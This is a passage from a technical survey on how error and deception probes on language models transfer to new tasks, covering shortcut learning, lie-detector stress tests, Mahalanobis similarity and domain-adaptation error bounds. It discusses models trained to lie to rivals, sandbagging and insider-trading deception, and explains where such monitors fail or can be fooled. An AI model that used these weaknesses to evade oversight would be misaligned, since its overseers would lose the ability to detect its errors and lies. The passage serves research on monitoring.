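Suppose a dataset has 100 long answers, of which 80 are correct, and 100 short answers, of which 20 are correct. With ordinary labels, a probe that uses only length is right 80% of the time. Suppose we instead append "True" to one copy of each answer and "False" to another, and label each copy by whether the word agrees with the answer's correctness. Among the long answers, "True" agrees with 80 and disagrees with 20, while "False" agrees with 20 and disagrees with 80. Long answers therefore have 100 agreements and 100 disagreements, as do short answers, so length alone does not predict the label. The same holds for any other feature of the question and answer, and for the appended word by itself.

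The protection is incomplete because a probe could still combine length with the word. If it predicted agreement for long answers followed by "True" and short answers followed by "False", and disagreement otherwise, it would again be right 80% of the time. A linear probe cannot compute this combination from separate features for length and word, but a small neural network can. Bhandari and colleagues favour small neural networks and acknowledge that they have not ruled out this possibility.

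They trained their probes only on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes to predict correctness from the last token of the answer. The table gives AUROC for both kinds of probe.

| Model | Test data | Four-class probe | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
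| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The four-class probes did better than the ordinary probes on five of the six transfer tests, with an average gain of 0.05 across all six. On Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe was better on TriviaQA and worse on the other datasets, which is what removing a shortcut should produce. On Qwen, the four-class probe was already 0.12 better on TriviaQA, so it may have done better on HaluEval simply because it was a better probe. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so some of the gain may come from the appended word instead of the labels. All three datasets consist of factual questions, so the results don't show that four-class labelling would help with a move from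 trivia to code.

A monitor built this way also has to append the word when it is deployed. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the four-class probes to the last token of the answer, the neural-network probe still worked on Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.70, but did no better than chance on Llama and Qwen.

In the same study, the neural networks beat the best linear probes on TriviaQA by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC, so a low score from a native linear probe can understate the signal on a target task.

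### Shortcuts in the situation

Lie probes can take another kind of shortcut, such as recognizing an instruction to deceive instead of the lie itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. It paired each persona's false answer with the true answer that the model gave as an ordinary assistant. In the easier version, only the false answers follow a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognizing the prompt. Many of the eight published probes it tested failed the harder version, in which both answers follow the same persona prompt.

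Von Klinski and colleagues then built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something else a probe might track, such as how probable the text is, what the persona believes, or whether the answer follows instructions. In one, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, so "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. This suggests that changing the training data can remove a shortcut once someone has identified it.

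Deception probes can also fail by raising false alarms. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind research on AI deception, reports high false alarm rates on sarcasm, on recited or translated lines, and on characters who are ignorant of modern facts, all of which it labels as honest. Von Klinski and colleagues instead count a persona's false statement as a lie, because a user would see the same false content whatever the model's reason for writing it. A probe that flags the medieval physician is therefore right by von Klinski and colleagues' standard and wrong by that of *Position*. A team has to choose a standard before it can say whether its probe relies on a shortcut.

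*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that such a shortcut can reverse a probe almost completely. In its experiments, a model plays a game where the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true answer and the answer the game calls for are always the same in ally rounds and opposite in rival rounds, so a probe trained only on ally rounds could fit its labels by tracking either one. On a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, a truth probe trained this way had an AUROC of 0.006 in rival rounds. Training the probe on both kinds of round raised this to 1.000.

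The second score shows that the truth was still readable, although the first could suggest that the model had stopped representing it. The joint probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model held a belief about it. Testing on the source task cannot catch this problem. In a further experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on new ally rounds, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival rounds.

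### Shared and task-specific directions

Some researchers argue that models have no common direction for truth. Azizian and colleagues concluded this from the low similarity between their probes' weights, and Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They subtract the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, and use the resulting direction to score new answers. They computed such directions for science reasoning, biology and TruthfulQA, using 50 questions for each. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, no two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17.

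Their transfer results are consistent with this. In the three smallest models, choosing TruthfulQA answers with the science direction instead of token probabilities raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points, while using TruthfulQA's own direction raised it by 38 to 45. On HellaSwag, a test of plausible sentence endings, the science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. It transferred to most of the other factual subjects they tried.

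*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that general and task-specific directions coexist. Its five types of truth are definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Its main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B. The sycophantic lies come from science and maths questions where the model changed its answer to match that of a user who claimed expertise. In the expectation-inverted data, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the request and counts as the lie.

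Probes trained on the five types transferred well among those types but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types. The labels probably explain much of this reversal, because they mark true statements as lies.

A single linear probe trained on all the domains recovered the lost performance, doing about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. After removing the directions that worked across domains, the researchers still found others that worked on one domain and were close to chance elsewhere. This supports the claim that both general and domain-specific directions exist.

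Poor transfer and low cosines between probes do not establish that directions are wholly task-specific. When a probe trained on one task transfers poorly to another, a different direction that works better for both may still exist. A jointly trained direction would have tested this, but Armstrong and colleagues did not report one. Probes can also transfer well despite a low cosine. In the *Truthfulness Spectrum* experiments, the plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, including the definitional and empirical probes, yet the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

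However, a shared direction is of limited use to a team without labels for the new task. The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was trained with labels from every domain, and the paper warns that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors. The shared direction may also be a sum of separate task-specific ones. When the researchers pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations along task-specific truth directions, the model usually favoured correct answers slightly more, but pushing along the general direction made it favour them slightly less.

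Directions can also change during training. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, before these were trained further into chat assistants. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59. The Qwen models showed the same effect only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. A transfer result from a base model may therefore be too optimistic for the chat model built on it.

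### Finding the part of the signal that transfers

Sometimes the source data contain a direction that transfers, but the probe mixes it with features that do not. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* by restricting what a probe could read. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets reached more than 0.93 on both insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging, so the signal was present in the target data.

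They then split the source activations into principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction at right angles to all the earlier ones that accounts for the most remaining variation. They started with no components and repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 most improved the AUROC on labelled target examples, until the AUROC stopped improving. The weights still came from the source labels alone.

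Selecting between 8 and 15 components was enough to raise the weaker insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.929 and the sandbagging score from 0.606 to 0.832 on target examples not used in the selection. The role-play labels therefore contained most of the information the probe needed, but the original probe gave too much weight to features specific to role-play.

Finding the right components without target labels is harder. The components that the source probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. Yoo and Skapars had more success using a language model as a judge. For each component, they gave it the highest- and lowest-scoring source examples, and it described the contrast between them and rated how well that contrast would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset but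 only 0.662 on sandbagging. These results cover one model and one source dataset, so the judge's ratings are not yet a dependable way to build a monitor.

Keeping the components with the most variation is a poor substitute, because it did much worse on the two harder targets. Bhandari and colleagues found a similar problem with factual questions. When they kept only the 64 leading directions of Gemma's activations, their probe retained 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but 56% on PopQA. A simplified probe can therefore keep most of its performance on its own task while losing much of its ability to transfer.

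### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Plain cosine similarity treats every direction in activation space alike. Activations barely vary along most of them, so two probes can have very different weights there and still give almost the same scores. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the target activations vary along it:

similarity = (a·Σb) / (√(a·Σa) × √(b·Σb))

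Here a and b are the weights of the transferred and native probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data.

For example, the probes a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are at right angles, so their plain cosine is 0. Suppose the two entries of the target activations vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The similarity is then (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98, and the probes put the target examples in nearly the same order.

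In the *Truthfulness Spectrum* experiments, a straight-line fit on this similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in the transferred probe's AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for plain cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) then proved why the relation is nearly linear in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*.

The proof assumes that the target has equal numbers of errors and correct outputs, and that a probe's scores follow a bell curve within each class. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores on the transferred probe, measured in within-class standard deviations. The difference between the scores of a random error and a random correct output then has mean s and variance 2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

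AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The similarity also depends on z, the largest separation that any linear probe could reach on the target:

similarity = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

As z grows, this tends to s/√(4 + s²), because a native probe that separates the classes completely gives scores that are effectively the labels. The similarity then becomes the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels.

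| Separation s | AUROC | Similarity for large z | Straight-line estimate of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The last column is 0.5 + 0.564 × similarity, where 0.564 is the theorem's slope for probes near chance. AUROC and similarity both level off as s increases, and their curves have such similar shapes that plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

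Ying and colleagues tested the relation on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. For truthfulness, R² was 0.980 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.935 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.994 on Qwen-2.5-7B. It stayed above 0.93 in all the other layers and subject areas they tried, while R² for plain cosine similarity ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. They calculated the similarity on one half of the target data and AUROC on the other, so the fit does not come from using the same examples twice.

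Four conditions weaken the relation:

- Using the covariance within each class instead of the covariance of all the target data lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83.
- Using the difference between class averages as the native probe, in place of logistic regression or a similar method, lowered it to 0.79.
- When even the best linear probe separates the classes poorly, each task has its own slope. In a simulation with four such tasks, one line for all of them had an R² of 0.67.
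- When one class is much rarer than the other, the slope becomes steeper. Simulated tasks with increasingly rare classes had an R² of 0.84.

The last two conditions are common in error detection. If 6% of outputs are wrong and s is 1, AUROC is still 0.76, but the formula for unequal classes gives a similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.45 for equal classes. From 0.23, the straight line would estimate an AUROC of 0.63.

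When separation is poor, the straight line instead overestimates AUROC. If the best possible probe on a balanced target has an AUROC of 0.80, z is about 1.19. A transferred probe with s = 0.5 then has a similarity of 0.47. The line would give it an AUROC of 0.77, but the true value is 0.64. Ying and colleagues did not have this problem because native probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on all their datasets. For a typical error detector, the line is not a safe way to convert similarity into AUROC.

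### What the similarity adds when labels are needed anyway

The main objection to the measure is that it needs a native probe, which takes labelled target examples to train. A team with those labels could run the transferred probe on them and compute AUROC directly, without assuming bell curves or balanced classes. That is a better way to find out whether this probe works on this task.

The similarity is more useful for explaining a result. If a transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.62, the direct test cannot show whether the task is hard or the direction is wrong. If the native probe has an AUROC of 0.65 and the similarity is 0.9, both probes detect nearly the same signal, and that signal is weak. If the native AUROC is 0.95 and the similarity is 0.2, the direction is wrong and retraining should help. The similarity can also show which of a team's labelled tasks share a direction, which helps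 the team choose training data for a broader probe.

Predicting failure before anyone has labelled the target would require estimating both the covariance matrix and the native direction without labels. The covariance matrix needs only activations, but the native direction is harder to estimate. Ying and colleagues suggest using an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation. Nobody appears to have tested this yet, and a direction found without labels could itself reflect a shortcut.

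## Computing an error bound for the new task

An error bound is a proven upper limit on how often a particular probe can be wrong on a particular target task. A low bound would be much stronger evidence that the probe will work than a base rate, which describes what happened to other probes on other tasks. The standard bound combines labelled source data, an unlabelled batch from the target and one quantity that nobody can measure without target labels. The need for those labels severely limits what a team can learn from the bound before deployment.

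### The standard bound

The bound treats a probe as a classifier with its threshold already set, so that it labels every output either "error" or "correct". The probe's own error is the share of outputs it labels wrongly, counting both missed errors and false alarms. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ d(HΔH) + λ

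H is the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all linear probes on one layer with every possible threshold. The terms on the right are:

- **Source error:** the share of source examples that the probe labels wrongly.
- **d(HΔH), the HΔH divergence:** a measure of how differently two classifiers can behave on the two tasks. Any pair of classifiers in H disagrees on some share of the source examples and some share of the target examples. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair can produce, so it runs from 0 to 2. It depends only on activations, so it needs no labels.
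- **λ, the joint error:** the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach.

The proof takes three steps. Let h be the probe and h* the classifier that reaches λ.

1. When h is wrong about a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the share of target examples on which they disagree.
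2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on at most ½ d(HΔH) more of the target examples than of the source examples.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. Steps 1 and 3 use the triangle inequality for classifiers, which means the disagreement between two labellings is at most the sum of their disagreements with a third.

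Suppose the probe has a source error of 0.10, h* has errors of 0.04 on the source and 0.06 on the target, and half the divergence is 0.20. The probe and h* then disagree on at most 0.14 of the source examples, and therefore on at most 0.34 of the target examples. Adding h*'s target error bounds the probe's target error at 0.40.

### Estimating the divergence

Finding the pair of classifiers with the largest gap is computationally intractable, so researchers use an approximation. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, trained a domain classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If e is its error on equal numbers of both, then

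approximate divergence = 2(1 − 2e)

A domain classifier that can only guess has e = 0.5 and gives a divergence of 0. A perfect one gives 2. For a probe with a source error of 0.10, two cases look like this:

| Domain classifier's error e | Half the divergence | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.00 + λ |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 + λ |

The first bound is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The second would be informative if λ were small and the divergence estimate were reliable.

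However, the estimate is usually too low. Training rarely finds the linear domain classifier with the lowest possible error, so the measured e may be too high. The theorem also depends on the regions where two classifiers disagree, and a single boundary can't trace every such region. Suppose activations were single numbers, with source examples spread evenly between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, and target examples between 1 and 2. The best single cut-off classifies every target example correctly but gets half the source examples wrong, so e is 0.25 and half the estimated divergence is 0.50. But two classifiers with cut-offs at 1 and 2 disagree on every target example and no source example, so half the true divergence is 1. For this reason, Ben-David and colleagues warned in 2006 that the approximation does not give a valid upper bound on target error.

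The full theorem also has an allowance for sampling error, which the short form leaves out:

4 × √((2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each task, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are. For linear probes it is one more than the number of weights, or 2,561 for Gemma-3-4B. With 10,000 examples from each task and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 9.0, and anything above 1 is useless. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 160 million examples from each task. Ben-David and colleagues did not compute the full bound in their 2010 experiments because they had far too little data for a meaningful number.

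### Why activations push the bound towards 1

Leaving out the sampling allowance doesn't make the bound useful, because most tasks are easy to tell apart by their activations. Activations reflect topic, language, prompt format and much else besides correctness, and small differences add up over many directions.

Suppose two tasks are normally distributed and their means differ by 0.2 standard deviations along each of k independent directions. The best domain classifier then has an error e of Φ(−0.1√k), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. With one direction, e is 0.46 and half the divergence is 0.08. With 100 directions they are 0.16 and 0.68, and with 400 they are 0.02 and 0.95. If all 400 directions were unrelated to the errors the probe is meant to detect, a probe that ignored them could work equally well on both tasks, yet its bound would be close to 1 or above it.

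The 2006 experiments illustrate how misleading this can be. Ben-David and colleagues moved a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, from financial news to biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the text:

| Representation | Approximate divergence | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 million original features | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| 200 random combinations of those features | 0.223 | 0.561 |
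| 200 combinations chosen for behaving alike in both domains | 0.211 | 0.216 |

With the original features, the two kinds of text were almost perfectly distinguishable, with an e of about 0.05, and the tagger still got three-quarters of the tags right. The random combinations hid the difference between the domains but also much of the information the tagger needed, and its error more than doubled. A team that picked a layer or projection only because it lowered the divergence could discard useful information in the same way.

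Divergence is more useful for comparing tasks when the representation stays the same. In the 2010 experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that more distant source categories led to higher error on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, so they used the bound as a guide to the shape of the error curve, not to the amount of error.

### The joint error needs target labels

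λ includes a target error, so estimating it takes target labels, and a team with enough of those could measure the probe's target error directly.

Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible in their product-review experiments because people use many of the same words to praise or criticize any product, so one classifier can plausibly serve every category. There is no comparable argument for error detectors. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that the direction separating hallucinated from correct answers differs greatly between datasets, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12. When cosines are low, a team can't assume that λ is small, although the *Truthfulness Spectrum* experiments showed that a good joint probe is still possible.

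λ must be large when even the best possible target probe has a high error, because λ can't be lower than that error. Poulis and colleagues' native probe for three-operation equations had an AUROC of 0.59, which corresponds to an error of about 0.44 if true and false equations are equally common and the scores are normally distributed. If no other linear probe does much better, λ is at least about 0.44 for every source task.

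*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample that shows how wrong an assessor can be if they ignore λ. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either task.

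Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input gives both tasks the same distribution over the range from 0 to 1, so the divergence is 0. But class 1 is the upper half of the range in the source and the lower half in the target. Any label a classifier gives to a value is therefore right on one task and wrong on the other. Its two errors always sum to 1, so a classifier with a source error of 0 has a target error of 1.

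The bound still holds, since λ is now 1 and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. But a team without target labels can estimate only the source error and the divergence, which are both 0. For a probe, this case would be pure concept shift.

### Aligning the tasks can make matters worse

In that counterexample, one classifier could work for both tasks until alignment moved the inputs. Some hallucination detectors rely on a similar step. *TruthPrInt* (2025) looks for objects that a vision-language model describes but that are not in the image. It projects hidden states from the training and test data into a shared space where their distributions are similar, while trying to keep the features related to hallucination. Without test labels, a team can check whether the distributions are similar but not whether those features still have the same meaning.

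Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they adapted classifiers between datasets of handwritten and photographed digits. Accuracy on the target rose during the first few training iterations, then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving.

They also proved a lower limit on error that applies when the two tasks have different shares of each class:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_activations)²

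Each D is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. D_labels compares the shares of errors in the two tasks, and D_activations compares the activations. The limit applies when D_labels is at least as large as D_activations.

Paganelli and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B was wrong on 28.4% of maths problems in English and 85.5% of the same problems in Swahili. Perfectly aligning the activations would make D_activations 0, and the probe's error rates in the two languages would then have to sum to at least 0.13. A simpler argument gives a much stronger limit in this case. With identical activations, the probe would flag the same share of answers in both languages, but the shares that are wrong differ by 57.1 percentage points. The two error rates would therefore sum to at least 0.571, whatever share the probe flagged. If it flagged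 28.4%, for example, the wrong answers it missed would make up at least 57.1% of all Swahili answers.

A low divergence is therefore a bad sign when a team has reason to think the model makes many more mistakes on the target task. If the activations look the same on both tasks but the error rates differ greatly, the probe must be wrong about many outputs on at least one task.

### Bounds that replace the joint error

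Zhao and colleagues also derived a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules, meaning the difference in the chance of an error for the same activation. This term is 0 under covariate shift, but measuring it in any other case again requires target labels.

The difference between the source and target rules may not be well defined. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the source rule is arbitrary for target inputs that fall where the source has none, so its difference from the target rule is arbitrary too. This would usually happen when activations separate the tasks almost completely. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows the same input to have different labels and applies to learned representations as well as raw data. That suits probes better,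 since two outputs with nearly identical activations can differ in correctness.

Many bounds in this literature contain a term that nobody can estimate. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) marked 16 of the 24 groups of bounds in their overview as containing such a term.

### Why a better algorithm would not help

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a better method could make up for the missing labels under three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for a source-trained classifier to work on the target, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

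One construction uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points belong to the source and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points belong to the target. Because the points alternate, classifiers with a single cut-off can hardly separate the two tasks, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds because the tasks share no points, so their labels can't conflict. But the target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and the available data would be the same. Whatever a method predicts, its errors in the two cases sum to 1, so its error is at least ½ in one of them. Collecting more source labels or more unlabelled target data doesn't change this.

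The construction is artificial, but covariate shift is just as hard to check when the inputs are activations. Each activation vector has thousands of entries, so the same vector will almost never occur in both tasks. Any set of target labels is therefore compatible with covariate shift, unless the team also assumes that nearby activations have similar chances of error.

The same work shows the risk of re-weighting, a standard remedy for covariate shift that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target. Ben-David and colleagues built two problems with the same source data and the same unlabelled target data, so a team with only that data could not tell which problem it had. Re-weighting reduced the target error from 1 to almost 0 in one problem, but raised it from 0 to almost 1 in the other, where the labelling rule changed between tasks.

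### A low error can belong to a silent monitor

For most monitors, even a valid bound limits the wrong quantity, because it counts missed errors and false alarms together. If 2% of outputs are errors, a monitor that never raises an alarm misses every one but has an error rate of only 0.02. A bound of 0.20 allows up to 200 wrong labels per 1,000 outputs, which could include all 20 errors missed and 180 false alarms.

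Missed errors are part of the probe's total error, so

detection rate ≥ 1 − (target error / share of outputs that are errors)

A bound of 0.20 guarantees a detection rate of at least 50% when 40% of outputs are errors, but it guarantees no minimum detection rate when only 2% are. At a 2% error rate, the bound would have to be 0.01 or lower to guarantee that the monitor catches half the errors. A bound of 0.20 would still limit the false alarm rate to about 20%, though that could be far too many alarms.

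When errors are rare, λ can also be low even if no useful probe works on both tasks. For example, if 2% of outputs are wrong on each task, a classifier that never flags anything has a joint error of 0.04, so λ is at most 0.04. Giving errors and correct outputs equal total weight would fix this, because that classifier would then have an error of 0.5 on each task. But a team would need to know which target outputs are wrong to balance the target data this way.

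Some guarantees cover the false alarm rate, which is the rate that matters to the people who handle the alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) derives one from a sample of scores on negative cases, which for an error detector are correct outputs. If a team sets the threshold at the highest score among 200 correct outputs, it can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1.5%. This holds only if the new outputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the 200, so a team can't use scores from trivia questions to bound the false alarm rate on legal questions.

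### Disagreement discrepancy

The standard bound is loose partly because it covers every classifier in H at once. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) bounds the error of one classifier at a time. The disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers is the share of target examples on which they disagree minus the share of source examples on which they do. If one is the probe and the other is the true labelling rule, the discrepancy equals the increase in the probe's error from source to target.

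Since the true rule is unknown, Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, called a critic, to stand in for a bad case. Applied to a probe, the procedure would be:

1. Run the probe on source and target examples and record its labels.
2. Train a linear critic to give the same labels as the probe on the source and the opposite labels on the target.
3. Repeat with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out examples.
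4. Add this discrepancy to the probe's source error, along with an allowance for sampling error.

With n_S source and n_T target examples held out, the allowance is √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)). It doesn't grow with the number of weights, because the held-out examples aren't used in training. Suppose the probe's source error is 0.10 and the best critic disagrees with it on 5% of source examples and 30% of target examples. With 2,000 held-out examples from each task and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.10 + (0.30 − 0.05) + 0.08 = 0.43.

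The bound assumes that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. The argument is that the critic is trained specifically to make the probe appear inaccurate on the target, whereas the true labels are not chosen for that purpose. But Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the case for trusting it is mainly empirical.

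The error bound was tested on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table covers classifiers that were not trained to hide the difference between source and target. Coverage is the share of shifts where the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Coverage | Average gap between predicted and true error |
|---|---|---|
| Critic using all the features | 100% | 0.28 |
| Critic using only the classifier's output scores | 99% | 0.15 |
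| The same, without the sampling allowance | 76% | 0.08 |
| Four existing estimates without a guarantee | 12% to 30% | 0.07 to 0.11 |

This is a large improvement on a bound that usually exceeds 1. Still, an average gap of 0.15 is wide for a monitor meant to detect rare errors.

The method was less reliable when training had deliberately made source and target features hard to distinguish. Coverage for the version using output scores fell to 75%, because a critic can't use a difference that the features no longer contain. In the extreme case, Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the two tasks have identical inputs, so every critic has a discrepancy of 0. The bound for a classifier with no source error is then just the sampling allowance, although the true target error is 1.

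Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, showed that the disagreement bound needs λ added to it if the source and target labelling rules differ. They then assumed a common rule so that λ would be 0. To tighten the bound, they gave less weight to target examples that a domain classifier mistook for source examples, because the critic has to agree and disagree with the classifier at once where source and target examples overlap. The resulting bounds were tighter on several datasets and remained reliable. This change assumes that the classifier does no worse on the target than on the source where the two overlap, and concept shift can violate that assumption.

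A poorly trained critic can also make the bound too low by finding too small a discrepancy. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that the loss function Rosenfeld and Garg used can fail to find the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. A replacement loss found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of their tests. With only two classes, as in a probe, the original loss reduces to ordinary logistic loss with the target labels reversed, so this flaw should not arise. A linear critic could still miss a damaging nonlinear labelling rule.

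### What would change for a language-model probe

Nobody appears to have published a cross-task error bound computed on a language-model probe. The closest results answer other questions:

- *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) bounds the errors of a detector that uses hidden states to recognize machine-written text. The bound depends on the size of the shift, which the theory takes as given.
- *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) also deals with machine-written text and applies a divergence bound like the one above. It still contains the joint error.
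- *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) bounds how much a probe's scores change when someone carries the probe from one representation to a matching one. It does not bound the probe's error on a new task.

The good results for disagreement discrepancy come from image classifiers and may not carry over to probes. The tighter version gives the critic only the classifier's output scores. A probe has just one score, rather than one for each class, so a linear critic could do little more than move the probe's threshold or flip its predictions. It might miss a change in which activations accompany errors, which would make the bound too low.

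Giving the critic all the activations could cause the opposite problem. Suppose the two tasks' activations differ so much that a linear critic can agree with the probe on every source example and still call every target output an error. If the probe flags 10% of target outputs, this critic disagrees with it on the other 90%. Adding a source error of 0.10 brings the bound to 1.00 before any allowance for sampling. The fewer target outputs the probe flags, the larger the bound. Testing both versions on tasks that already have labels would show whether either is useful for probes.

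### How to use the result

A bound near 1 means the unlabelled data are compatible with almost complete failure, so they give no grounds for confidence in the probe. The probe may still work, however. The part-of-speech tagger would have had a bound of at least 0.90, but its actual error was 0.25.

A low error bound should be reported with its assumption, so that a reviewer knows what to question. The second case in the first table is accurately summarized as "at most 0.20 plus the joint error, if the domain classifier has not understated the divergence", whereas "at most 0.20" alone is false. For disagreement discrepancy, the assumption is that the true labels are no worse for the probe than the critic's labels.

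The unlabelled batch cannot provide evidence for these assumptions. Joint probes on similar labelled tasks can show whether λ is usually small on those tasks, but the new task may be an exception. Even if every assumption holds, the bound applies to only one threshold, so it does not give an AUROC or show where a better threshold might be.

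## Measuring how far the new task's activations have shifted

An error bound describes the worst case, so it can be close to 1 even for a probe that works. An assessor with an unlabelled batch can also measure how far the target activations have moved from the source activations and whether that movement changes the probe's scores. The four common measurements all take little compute. They are good at showing that two tasks differ but much worse at showing whether the difference will harm the probe.

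### Setting a null level

Two samples from the same task never look identical, so each measurement needs a null level, the highest value that chance alone would usually produce. The assessor can find it by splitting the source data:

1. Set aside source examples that the probe did not train on. A probe separates its own training examples unusually well, so their scores would differ from the target's even without a shift.
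2. Draw two random groups from these examples, each as large as the target batch, and compute the measurement between them. Examples that share a question or document should stay in the same group.
3. Repeat this about 200 times and take the value that only 5% of the splits exceed.
4. Compute the measurement between the target batch and a source group of the same size, and compare it with that value.

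A batch of 200 target examples therefore requires at least 400 held-out source examples. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) similarly uses split halves to find how large an angle between two class directions could come from sampling alone.

Random splits show only whether there is any shift. The assessor can also split the source data by topic to judge the shift's size. Suppose a trivia probe works equally well on history and sport, even though a domain classifier tells the two topics apart with an AUROC of 0.95. An AUROC of 0.95 between trivia and legal questions is then not, by itself, a reason to expect the probe to fail on legal questions.

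### Domain classifier

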